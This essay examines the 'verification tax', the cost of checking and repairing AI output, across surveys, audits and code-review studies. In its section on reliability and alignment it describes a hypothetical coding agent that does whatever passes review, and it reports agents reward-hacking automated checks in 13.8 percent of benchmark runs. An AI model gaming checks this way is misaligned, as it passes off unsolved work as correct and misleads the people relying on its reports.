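# The verification tax on AI and what it reveals about trustworthiness

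## What the verification tax is and why it might measure trust

The verification tax is the work of checking what AI systems produce and fixing the faults found. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh (2026) describes an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI tools. She has found enough faults in the drafts that she now sets aside time to check them. She still saves time if checking and fixing the drafts takes less time than writing them used to. Presumably she also reread her own itineraries before she had the tools, so only the work beyond this baseline checking is new.

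Firms face the same verification tax on a larger scale when AI writes their code, legal briefs or patient notes. Some of it shows up in wages and computing bills, and what people spend on checking a machine may show how far they trust it, and perhaps how far it deserves their trust. Whether that inference holds depends on who pays, what they are checking for and why they might stop checking.

### The term and its rivals

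The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) used the phrase "verification tax" in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, printed in the Taipei Times on 30 April 2026, to explain why he expects AI to do less for productivity than the computer did. Frey points out that a spreadsheet can turn a bad input into a bad total but does not make up arithmetic, whereas a language model can produce a false citation that looks as good as a true one. So wherever somebody has to answer for the result, he treats AI output as a draft and counts the net gain as the time saved in drafting less the time spent checking. The person checking needs the expertise that the AI was supposed to replace. Frey therefore worries that firms that stop training junior lawyers and analysts will later lack people who can catch the errors.

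The verification tax arises because AI text can cost more to check than to generate. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from AI-written misinformation, measured this difference for fabricated news-style articles. The cheapest models wrote an article for about a tenth of a cent, and fact-checking it with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost on average. These are machine costs for deliberately false articles, so the ratio doesn't apply to an itinerary that isn't meant to deceive, but the reason for the gap does. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) gives that reason for scientific papers: a generator only has to produce something plausible, while a checker has to find out whether it is reliable, which can't be determined from the surface of the text.

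Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model on this asymmetry in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that when machines make execution cheap, the scarce resource is "human verification bandwidth", people's limited capacity to validate results and take responsibility for them. They call the distance between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the Measurability Gap. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini expects this gap to create a business he calls "liability as a service", in which firms that understand an AI system's risks well enough insure its results.

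Other writers use other names, and the names do not all cover the same work. Tech.co's *What Is the AI Rework Tax?* (2026) applies its title phrase to the time and money that businesses lose in reviewing, editing and correcting AI errors. The software company Workday speaks of an "AI tax on productivity" in *Beyond Productivity* (2026), and counts only the fixing. "Botsitting" comes from Glean's *Workers say AI saves 11 hours a week* (2026), a release by a company that sells workplace AI, and means the unrecognised work of making AI usable. It is the widest of these terms, because it takes in feeding the system background information and carrying text from one tool to another, neither of which is checking. The word reached the *Harvard Business Review* in August, when Hinds and Leonardi (2026) published *How Much Time Do Your Employees Spend Botsitting?*

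The tax is also calculated in different ways. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) defines a Verification Tax for software as the cost of automated tests, review, security analysis and rework, divided by the cost of generating the code. Workday divides time spent fixing by time saved. A third ratio, the verification share, divides the cost of checking by the full cost of getting the work done with AI, and leaves repair as a separate figure. Suppose a job costs $1 to generate, $3 to check and $1 to repair, and saves $10 worth of time. Bhati's ratio is then 400 percent, a ratio like Workday's is 10 percent and the verification share is 60 percent, so a percentage is of little use without its denominator.

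### The burden on the person who checks

Feigh calls what checking demands of a person the verification burden. A writer generally knows when a draft is good enough, but a checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, and so has no obvious point at which to stop. Airport screeners face a similar task, and they miss unusual threats more often than common ones. Each error found takes more time to correct and recheck, and people become less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix needs. It is also hard to stay motivated when an hour of checking can produce no visible result, and people gradually check a machine less carefully when it has usually been right, a tendency known as automation complacency. According to Feigh, the studies show that the speed of producing output is an incomplete measure of productivity, but they do not establish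 a universal verification "tax".

The problem is older than generative AI. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods analysed a hypothetical computer consultant of the kind engineers were then building. The user gathers data for the machine, which offers a solution that the user accepts or overrides. The user formally keeps the authority to decide, but Woods argued that a person who is responsible for the outcome and can only say yes or no is in a responsibility-authority double bind. That person may reject whatever the machine offers, finding or creating grounds to call it unreliable, or may stop deciding and always accept its answer because the consequences of wrongly overriding it would be too serious. A doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist normally escapes the bind because the specialist takes on both the authority and the responsibility.

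The user could solve the problem independently and compare answers, but then the machine has saved no work. Woods quotes a complaint from integrated circuit design about programs that do the whole layout themselves but leave five wires unconnected. The engineer then has to rethink the entire problem because they don't know why the program placed anything where it did.

Woods also suggested using signal detection theory to describe how well people filter a machine's output. Performance depends partly on sensitivity, the person's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It also depends on the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. The distinction matters when we use checking time to measure trust. Checkers spend less time on each item when they lower the bar for acceptance,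 but also when the machine improves, so a drop in checking time doesn't show which has happened.

### Kinds of checking and who pays for them

The assistant's itineraries are an example of review before use, in which somebody checks the output before anyone acts on it. If the user does the review, it takes the user's time or costs the user's employer wages. Otherwise, other people have to check, correct or reject the work. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, managers, clients and colleagues among them. An unchecked document may also need checking several times, because every reader who needs to rely on it has to work through it again. Because many parties bear the verification cost, many times over, *Epistemic Infrastructures* denies that it is a flat tax.

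Correction, or rework, begins once a check has found something wrong. This work, too, often falls to someone other than the person who ran the AI. Workday's survey asked respondents how long they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output they had received from others, and its ratio compares that time with the time they saved themselves. The comparison is reasonable for a company as a whole but misleading for any single employee, because other people created the extra work.

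Monitoring during use has grown with AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little supervision. Whoever runs the agent pays for the computing that automated monitoring uses. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that self-verification at every step of a coding agent's run costs 3.0 to 3.9 times the price of an unchecked run, and that checking with a small local model costs 2.1 to 2.3 times that price. Checks can recover some of this cost, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes finishes in fewer steps. With sparse checking, at a rate of 0.15, the run would have to shrink by 22 percent to pay for self-verification and by 10 percent to pay for a checker that adds no charges from an outside provider. The largest reductions observed were 17 percent with one model and 19 percent with another, so sparse checking could roughly pay for itself with the cheaper checker but not with self-verification.

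People also monitor agents, and their attention costs more than computing does. At the AI company Anthropic, 80 percent of the delays in sessions with its Claude models come from agents waiting for human input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Not all of that input is checking, since an agent may just need an instruction. The delay is still time lost to supervision, and reviewers' timesheets would not record it.

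In an outside audit, a party independent of the user tests a system as a whole. The developer, the deploying firm or a public authority pays, depending on who ordered the audit. For such audits, "verification tax" also has a statistical meaning. *The Verification Tax* (2026) examines how finely an auditor can measure a system that rarely errs, using a fixed number of cases with known right answers. If the system errs at rate ε and the auditor has M such cases, the smallest discrepancy the audit can detect is the cube root of Lε/M, where L is a constant. The audit is informative only if this discrepancy is smaller than the error rate, so M must exceed L/ε². If L is 1, a system that errs once in a hundred cases requires more than 10,000 cases with known answers, and one that errs once in a thousand requires more than a million.

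A tenfold improvement in the system therefore makes the audit a hundred times larger. Audits also go out of date. The paper estimates how long an audit stays valid by dividing its tolerance by the rate at which the system's behaviour drifts, and the results range from months in medicine to hours in financial trading. It is hard to read spending simply as distrust, because on this account the cost of proving that a system is good rises as the system gets better.

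### Reliability, alignment and trustworthiness

Reliability is how often a system's output is correct and fit for its purpose. Alignment is whether the system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. A trustworthy system is one that people would be right to rely on without inspecting each result, and that takes both. (The verification tax is a different thing from the "alignment tax", which is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a model safe.)

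A system can be aligned but unreliable. A weak model may pursue the right goal and still get flight times wrong, so its users will spend a lot of effort checking its work. A system that is reliable but misaligned is harder to spot. Suppose two coding agents have the same spotless record on reviewed work, but one was trained to do what its users want and the other to do whatever passes review. As long as the reviews continue and are good, the two produce the same output. They behave differently only where review is weak or absent, and the record contains no evidence about how they behave there.

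Something similar already happens in tests. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks. Its first study found reward hacking in 13.8 percent of runs, meaning the agent exploited a shortcut through the automated check and left the intended problem unsolved. Researchers noticed those runs, but a firm that relied only on the automated check would have counted a successful shortcut as correct work, which would have raised its reliability figures.

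### Spending as a sign of trust

Spending on checks may indicate trust because of the incentives behind it. People who pay for checks and also bear the losses from errors have reason to keep checking while it is worth the money and to stop when it no longer is. If they stop, they may know something about how reliable the AI is. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) gives some support to the claim that people keep checking while it is worthwhile. It observes that physicians still review AI-written clinical notes because patients' safety is at stake, and that lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts punish those who file fabricated citations.

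Spending might also reveal what surveys and benchmarks miss. Surveys record impressions, and impressions of AI can be badly wrong. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers believed AI had made them faster when it had lengthened their work by 19 percent. Bhati notes that a benchmark usually starts from a well-formed task and ends when a hidden set of tests passes, whereas a company starts with incomplete requirements and has to deal with any problems after release. A firm that cuts its review budget is at least risking its own money on that whole process.

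Yet people also stop checking when they are tired, hurried or not liable for the result, whatever the quality of the AI. CBINEWS's *企业AI的隐性成本* (2026) summarises a survey for Glean in which 69 percent of users admitted to delivering AI work they had not verified. Rebecca Hinds, who heads the institute behind the survey, says that overloaded users of several agents may give up on verification. Workday found that 77 percent of daily users audit AI work at least as rigorously as human work. Both figures can be true, since a person can check carefully most days and let something through on a bad one, but only the Glean figure concerns what people do under pressure.

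Trust in AI can reduce checking, just as fatigue can. The economists Matthias Fahn and Jin Li point to evidence that people scrutinize work less once an algorithm has checked it, because careful reading then seems less worthwhile. Information Matters suggests that others may skip checking because they think an error is unlikely or that they are unlikely to be caught. Even people with a lot to lose can miss errors. Frey recounts how the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations that its own review missed and opposing counsel found.

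Bhati therefore warns that a low Verification Tax can be dangerous if it comes from skipped tests or from reviewers who approve changes without properly checking them. He wants engineers to lower the cost of checking while keeping reliability the same. Treating a fall in spending as a sign of trustworthiness requires at least showing that reliability didn't drop, which means knowing how many errors got past the checks before and after the fall.

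## Working out the share of cost that goes to checking

Measuring the verification tax requires deciding which work counts as checking, what to divide it by, and how much of it people would have done anyway. Depending on these decisions, the same answers from a Glean survey of office workers can yield a tax of 13 percent or 58 percent.

### What counts as checking

Suppose a firm uses AI to draft reports for its clients. The cost of checking includes the time staff spend reading drafts, looking up sources and recalculating figures, plus the fees for any software that automates these tasks. Correcting the mistakes they find is rework, which is counted separately. The cost of rework depends on how often the AI makes mistakes, whereas the firm pays for checks even when every draft is right.

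The cost of producing a draft includes the time spent writing prompts, supplying background information and waiting for the draft, although an employee who does something else while waiting loses little. An outside audit counts as checking, but it covers many reports, so the firm should spread the cost over all of them. An audit that costs $50,000 adds 50 cents to each of 100,000 reports, or $50 to each of 1,000.

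Surveys often mix these kinds of work together. Glean's respondents spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes 2.3 of those hours to giving the AI context, 2.2 to supervising its output and 1.7 to debugging its mistakes, which could mean rewriting the prompt or restarting the task. Only the supervision, about a third of the total, is checking in the strict sense.

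The share also depends on whether one counts hours or money. If a junior employee at $40 an hour spends an hour on a draft and a senior colleague at $120 an hour spends half an hour checking it, checking takes a third of the time but 60 percent of the money. AI drafts often need an expert to check them, so counting hours tends to understate the tax.

### Breaking the spending into three numbers

Once a firm has settled what to count, it can write its spending on checks as

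V = N × q × c

where N is the number of outputs, q is the fraction of them that somebody checks and c is the average cost of a check. The formula is simple, but it allows the firm to trace a change in spending to its source.

Suppose the firm's AI drafts 1,000 reports in one year and employees check all of them at $15 each, for a total of $15,000. The next year the AI drafts 3,000 reports and employees check 40 percent of them at $10 each, for a total of $12,000. Spending fell by 20 percent because N tripled, q fell to 0.4 of its old value, and c fell by a third (3 × 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.8). The totals alone don't show these larger changes, or that 1,800 reports went out unchecked in the second year, compared with none in the first.

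A fall in c needs careful interpretation, because c also falls when a tired reviewer skims. A skimmed report still counts as checked, so the skimming doesn't show up in q.

### Choosing what to divide by

For an average output, the verification share is

s = qc / (g + qc + r)

where g is the cost of producing the output with AI and r is the average cost of repairing it. N has dropped out. A firm can triple its output and its spending on checks, and its share will stay where it was.

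The share also depends heavily on g, the cost of drafting, which has nothing to do with how much anyone trusts the AI. Suppose each report costs $10 to draft and $15 to check, and repairs cost almost nothing. The share is 15/25, or 60 percent. The firm then switches to a tool that drafts a report for $1 and makes as many mistakes as the old one. The share rises to 15/16, or 94 percent, although the firm does no more checking than before and saves $9 per report. A check would have to cost $1.50 for the share to return to 60 percent.

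Bhati's ratio exaggerates this effect because it divides by the cost of generation alone, so it would rise from 150 percent to 1,500 percent. If AI gets cheaper faster than human attention does, either ratio will tend to rise even as AI becomes more reliable.

Many surveys instead divide checking time by the hours that AI saves. This ratio is useful for deciding whether AI is worth using, but it becomes very large when the savings are small. Half an hour of checking is 50 percent of an hour saved and 500 percent of six minutes saved. If AI saves no time, the ratio can't be calculated. The verification share avoids this problem because it divides by the full cost of a task, which is always more than zero.

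The programmer Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, compares the whole cost of using AI with the cost of doing without it. His formula is

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

W is the time a person takes to write a prompt, I is the time the AI takes to answer, C is the time the person takes to check the answer, and E is the AI's fee, converted into the human time it would buy. P is the probability that an answer is good enough to finish the task, so a task takes 1/P attempts on average. H is the time a person would need without AI. If the fraction is above 1, using AI takes more time than working without it, counting the fee as time.

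Glyph tests this with numbers he considers absurdly generous to AI. A person needs 45 minutes to do a task alone. Writing a prompt takes five minutes, the AI answers in one, checking the answer takes five, and the fee is negligible. If one in two answers is good enough, the fraction is 0.49. It rises to 0.73 at one in three, 0.98 at one in four, and 1.22 at one in five, where working alone would have been faster.

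The verification share is the same in all of these cases. Each attempt takes about 11 minutes, including five for checking, so checking takes 45 percent of the time whether the AI succeeds on half of its attempts or a fifth. But the checking time per finished task rises from 10 minutes to 25. A firm that publishes only its verification share could therefore miss a large drop in reliability, so it would help to report the checking time per finished task as well.

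### Subtracting the checking people did anyway

Employees checked each other's reports before they had AI. If checking a report cost $15 when a person wrote it and still costs $15 when AI writes it, AI has added nothing to the cost of checking, even if the verification share is 94 percent. The share describes how the firm spends its money now. The cost AI has added is the current cost of checking a report minus the cost before AI.

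The subtraction is easy when the amount of work stays the same, but that amount often changes. Suppose a team used to write 100 reports a year and check each one for $10, and now produces 150 with AI and checks each one for $12. Its yearly spending on checks rises from $1,000 to $1,800. Of that $800 increase, $300 comes from AI making each of the 150 checks $2 more expensive, and $500 comes from checking 50 more reports at the old price. Whether the $500 counts as part of the tax depends on whether anyone needed the extra reports.

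Workday, Tech.co and the research firm IDC don't subtract a baseline in their published calculations. That baseline could be large in finance, because accountants reconciled and reviewed figures long before AI. Philip Stoelman, a business owner whom Tech.co interviewed, thought 16 minutes of reworking per hour of AI use sounded reasonable, since the cleanup is often part of the normal workflow.

Workday came close to asking about the baseline when it had people compare how rigorously they check AI and human work, but its report describes the result in two ways. In one place, 77 percent of daily users check AI work at least as rigorously as human work. In another, 77 percent of a group of heavy users check it "with more rigor than human work". People who apply the same rigour to both may have no extra cost per check, so the first wording is compatible with a much smaller tax.

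### What the office surveys asked

Finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs, according to *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026), a press release from Sage, which sells accounting software. IDC, which carried out the survey, gives a more cautious account in *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026). The question covered outputs of "AI or automated systems", which could include software that finance departments have used for decades, and the answers may reflect the time of one person or of several people together. If the typical respondent was answering for three people, the figure would be about 4.3 hours each.

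The two documents also give different regional breakdowns of the sample. Sage reports that 63 percent of respondents were North American, but the share is 46 percent by IDC's counts. This hardly affects the average, because respondents in the two regions gave nearly the same answers.

*The AI efficiency paradox* (Schaffer, 2026), written for the workplace software services company Adaptavist, reports that 42 percent of workers spend more time verifying AI output than they save by using it. Unlike the other headline figures, this is a share of people, so nobody can convert it into a share of time. The document software company Foxit asked for hours. In its *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity*, executives believe that AI saves them 4.6 hours a week and spend 4 hours and 20 minutes validating its output. Other staff spend slightly more time validating than they save.

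| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | 6,000 digital workers in the US, UK and Australia, December 2025 to January 2026 | Hours AI saves; hours spent making it usable | 11 saved, 6.4 spent | Workplace AI |
| Workday | 3,200 leaders and employees at firms with revenue of at least $100 million, November 2025 | Own hours saved; hours fixing poor AI output from others | 37% of hours saved | Business software |
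| Tech.co | 300 owners and chief executives of small and medium businesses | Minutes of review, editing and fact-checking per hour of AI use | 26% | Publishing |
| Permenter and Bindels, for Sage | 2,275 finance decision-makers and influencers, February 2026 | Weekly hours checking output of AI or automated systems | 12.9 hours | Accounting software |
| Schaffer, for Adaptavist | 2,500 knowledge workers in five countries, March 2026 | Whether verifying takes longer than AI saves | 42% said it does | Workplace software services |
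| Foxit | 1,000 desk workers and 400 executives in the US and UK | Hours saved; hours validating | Staff: 3.6 saved, 3.8 spent | Document software |

Interpreting any of these figures requires knowing whether respondents had already subtracted the time they spent checking from the hours they reported saving. Workday calls its hours saved gross and subtracts the time lost to get a net figure.

Glean's 11 hours are almost certainly gross as well. Rebecca Hinds of Glean says in *Babysitting the Machine*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the figure comes from how much of their work output people report having automated. Glean's respondents put that share at 27 percent, and 27 percent of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours, so the 11 hours may be a share of output converted into time. Other questions in the survey gave figures from 10 to 14 hours. The writer Cal Newport reports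 in *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken* that Hinds told the Financial Times that workers leave out some of the time they spend waiting for agents and often don't count switching between tools. Hinds still considers the net effect for individuals positive, and subtracting 6.4 hours from 11 leaves 4.6.

Adaptavist's result depends even more on this distinction. Suppose AI cuts a worker's drafting time by five hours, and she then spends three hours checking. If she counts her saving as five hours, she will say that AI saves more time than verifying takes. If she counts it as the two hours left over, she will say the opposite, and Adaptavist will include her in the 42 percent even though she is two hours better off. It isn't clear from Schaffer's article which saving the respondents had in mind. Foxit's calculation has the same problem, because Foxit subtracts validation time from hours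 saved and would subtract it twice for anyone who had already done so.

### How much the denominators explain

Glean's 6.4 hours are 37 percent of the time its respondents spend on AI, so they spend about 17 hours a week on it in total. We can use that total to divide the same answers in different ways.

| Work counted, from Glean's survey | Hours a week | Share of hours saved | Share of time spent on AI |
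|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that makes AI usable | 6.4 | 58% | 37% |
| Supervising and debugging | 3.9 | 35% | 23% |
| Supervising only | 2.2 | 20% | 13% |

Glean's figures for supervising and debugging, added together, are the closest match to what Workday and Tech.co asked about, and the results are similar. The combined time equals 35 percent of hours saved in Glean's data, compared with 37 percent in Workday's. As a share of time spent on AI, it is 23 percent in Glean's data and 26 percent in Tech.co's.

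Tech.co's 26 percent is a share of the time people spend using AI, although Tech.co describes it as a share of the time AI saves. Its survey asked how many minutes people spend reviewing, editing or fact-checking for every hour of AI use. Tech.co took the midpoint of each range of answers and averaged them to get about 16 minutes, or 26 percent of an hour. If the business owners it surveyed save as much time per hour of AI use as Glean's workers do, that is about 41 percent of the time saved. So the headline figures from Glean, Workday and Tech.co range from 26 to 58 percent, but they range only from 35 to 41 percent when adjusted to cover similar work and use the same denominator.

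IDC also got 26 percent when it asked how much of the time saved goes to reconstructing how the AI reached its results. Tech.co's figure is the same only by coincidence, because it measures different work as a share of a different total.

Glean and Workday also agree less than they seem to. Workday estimates that highly engaged employees lose 1.5 weeks a year to fixing AI output, or little more than an hour a week. Glean's workers spend more than three times as long supervising and debugging, but they also claim to save much more time, so the two ratios are similar.

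Foxit and Glean, by contrast, report similar hours but very different percentages. Foxit's respondents spend 3.8 hours a week on review, and Glean's workers spend 3.9 hours supervising and debugging. Foxit's respondents think AI saves them 3.6 hours, so review takes 106 percent of the time saved. Glean's workers think it saves them 11 hours, so their share is 35 percent. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that Foxit's American respondents lost 10 minutes a week overall while its British ones gained two. Both the time saved and the time spent checking are guesses, so differences that small mean little.

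Much of the spread therefore comes from the estimates of time saved, and people seem to be particularly bad at making those.

### What people's own estimates are worth

The best evidence on this comes from the randomised trial that Feigh cites. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran it in early 2025 with 16 developers from major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster, a gap that Dubach (2026) puts at 39 points. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

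The slowdown in METR's original study may not have lasted. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. For developers who had taken part in the original study, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits, the estimate is 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, and that the true effect could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

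The missing tasks make it hard to establish a baseline for how long work takes without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers held back work specifically because they expected AI to speed it up. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal of how AI currently affects productivity. People who find AI more useful are less willing to let a researcher time them working without it, so a firm that wants a baseline should record it before AI takes over the work.

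The 2025 trial doesn't show how fast today's tools are, and its subjects were programmers, not accountants or office managers. Still, programmers working through their own to-do lists should be well placed to judge their speed, and they were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A smaller error than theirs would overturn Glean's result. If the 11 hours were really 6.4, the net saving would be zero.

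People probably misjudge checking time as well. Glyph compares using AI to playing a slot machine. A ten-minute prompt that saves four hours is memorable, while one that leads nowhere feels like ordinary computer use, and someone who eventually saves four hours may not notice having spent six on prompts. Glyph expects people to forget some of their checking and to underestimate how often they had to repeat it. Checking can also spread to colleagues. A junior developer who believes a wrong answer may later need a senior one to clear up the confusion, which takes time from both of them.

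If people overestimate the hours they save and underestimate the hours they spend checking, the surveys make the tax look smaller than it is. Most of the sponsors, however, have an interest in making it look larger. Glean sells software that supplies AI with a company's context, and giving AI context is the largest item in its 6.4 hours. Sage promotes AI whose reasoning finance teams can inspect, and its survey found that they want this. Adaptavist recommends using the AI features of project management tools. The survey answers could still be accurate, but a company with a remedy to sell has a reason to define the problem broadly and to lead with the largest number. Tech.co, a publisher, is the only sponsor in the table that isn't in the software business, and it has the smallest sample.

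METR uses surveys too, and considers them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. They are cheap, but they ask people for quantities that are hard to estimate. They are more believable on simpler matters, such as which chores people do or whether they check at all. Tech.co found that respondents who spent less than five minutes per hour of AI use on review saved the least time. This finding also relies on respondents' own estimates, but it is some reason not to treat a low tax as a sign that AI is working well.

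Records are a better guide to the cost of checking than memory, and software teams already have some because their tools log when a review begins and ends. But even good records are becoming harder to interpret. METR notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task. If a developer supervises four agents for an hour, recording an hour of checking for each task would count the same hour four times. A firm can avoid this by adding up each person's checking hours over a week and dividing the cost of those hours by the full cost of everything finished that week.

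## The cost of reviewing AI-written code

Several research groups have used logs from software teams' tools to track developers before and after they began using AI. At most of the firms studied, the amount of code and review work increased, but the amount of finished software grew much less.

### How code review works

A developer changes a program by editing a separate copy of the code, then submits a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version. The developer or an automated tool picks one or more colleagues as reviewers. The reviewers read the changed lines and comment on anything that looks wrong or unclear, and the developer replies or revises the code. This can go on for several rounds before a reviewer approves the change and somebody merges it. Merged changes reach users later, when the team bundles them into a release.

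GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, records when an author submits a pull request, when each reviewer comments or asks for changes, and when someone approves or merges it. Issue trackers such as Jira record when the team finishes the task the code was for. Researchers can therefore compare a team's reviews before and after it adopted AI, which gives them the baseline the office surveys lack.

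However, the log records when a reviewer acted, not how long they spent reading. If a change waits three days for a reviewer who then approves it in 20 minutes, the log shows a review time of three days. The delay may matter, but only the 20 minutes were spent checking. Teams also review code for reasons besides catching errors, such as teaching colleagues how it works, so they would do some review even if every draft were perfect.

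### What changed when firms adopted coding agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data combine GitHub activity with Jira tasks, calendars, staff records and AI tool use. Chen and Stratton study both AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer works, and AI agents, which work more independently.

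The researchers use staggered difference-in-differences, which compares firms that adopted AI coding agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and goes from 100 pull requests a month to 130, while a firm without agents goes from 100 to 105. The researchers would attribute the difference of 25 pull requests a month to the agents. Repeating the comparison across many adoption dates makes it less likely that another event in March explains the result.

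The method assumes that adopters and non-adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials take some firms much longer than others, for reasons that probably have little to do with their growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they started large projects. The estimates average over everyone at an adopting firm, including people who never open the tool, so the effect on users is probably larger.

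Chen and Stratton have revised the paper, and the figures have changed. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the review figures from the August version. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) gives the results of the November version, which has five more months of data.

| Effect of adopting agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
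|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (time to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished Jira issues | Small, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

The most important revision is to the estimated effect on finished issues. In the August version, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Their November estimate is above that limit, at 13.7 percent. The newer agents in the added months may be better at finishing tasks, but the change in the set of firms could also explain the higher estimate. In both versions, code grew much faster than finished work.

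The November version also splits the delay into the wait for a reviewer, which was 59.9 percent longer, and the review itself, which took 58.5 percent longer. Both figures are higher than the 56.1 percent for the whole, which couldn't happen if all three described the same pull requests, so they presumably come from different samples or models. Even the review time may include hours when the author was revising the code or the reviewer was doing something else.

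Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, and the estimated change was slightly negative. If the rise in pull requests is also per developer, bug reports per pull request fell by about a quarter. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams using AI approve code without really reading it and ship more faults. He withdrew both claims for these firms, but noted that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports aren't a count of outages. Some faults in code merged in July 2026 also would not have shown up by August, so the escape rate could have risen without affecting these figures yet.

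### From writing to reviewing

Delays don't measure work, so we can't use them to calculate the verification share. In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that adopting agents reduced coding labour by 22.7 percent and increased review labour by 43.4 percent. To calculate the share from these changes, we need to know how much of the work was review before adoption.

Assume that it was 20 percent. Out of every 100 hours, developers then spent 80 on coding and 20 on review. After adoption, coding takes 61.8 hours and review takes 28.7, for a total of 90.5. Review is now about 32 percent of the two combined. The result depends heavily on the assumed starting point:

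| Review's share before agents (assumed) | Review's share after | Total hours, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 83.9 |
| 20% | 32% | 90.5 |
| 30% | 44% | 97.1 |

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough check on the assumption. It surveyed 2,590 developers at Microsoft in July and August 2026, and the median respondent reported reviewing code for 6 to 10 hours a week. The middle of that range is eight hours. If eight hours are 32 percent of coding and review combined, coding takes another 17 hours, which leaves 15 hours of a 40-hour week for everything else, including meetings, and that seems reasonable. If eight hours are only 17 percent, coding and review together take 47 hours, more than the whole week. So a starting share of 10 percent looks too low, while 20 and 30 percent both remain possible.

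The check is rough because the hours are self-reported and come from a single company. Newman and colleagues also surveyed only people who had recently commented on code, which leaves out those who rarely review.

### A company that ordered twice the output

The firms Chen and Stratton studied put more labour into review when they got more code, but firms can respond in other ways. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI, within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

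The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and kept growing with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

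Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without leaving a comment. He and colleagues did not measure how long reviews took. If reviewers spent no more hours on review than before, they spent at most about half as long on each pull request, and the company's verification share may have fallen while its developers merged twice as much code.

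The target may have contributed to this. A pull request counted only once it was merged, so a reviewer who sent one back delayed the company's progress towards the target. For this reason, He and colleagues mainly counted submitted pull requests, though counting only merged ones barely changed their estimate.

Developers did not undo a larger share of changes after merging them, and fixes after merging did not become more common. These results are encouraging, but if the number of changes doubles and the share undone stays constant, developers still have twice as many mistakes to undo. Chen and Stratton's result on bugs is stronger on this point because reports per developer stayed about the same even though there was more code. None of these measures covers faults that nobody has noticed.

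He and his colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable place for AI, so its gain in output is better read as an upper limit than as a typical result. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### How much of the extra code becomes software

Firms can also generate code that they never release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI tool use by more than 100,000 developers. It matches each developer who adopts a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

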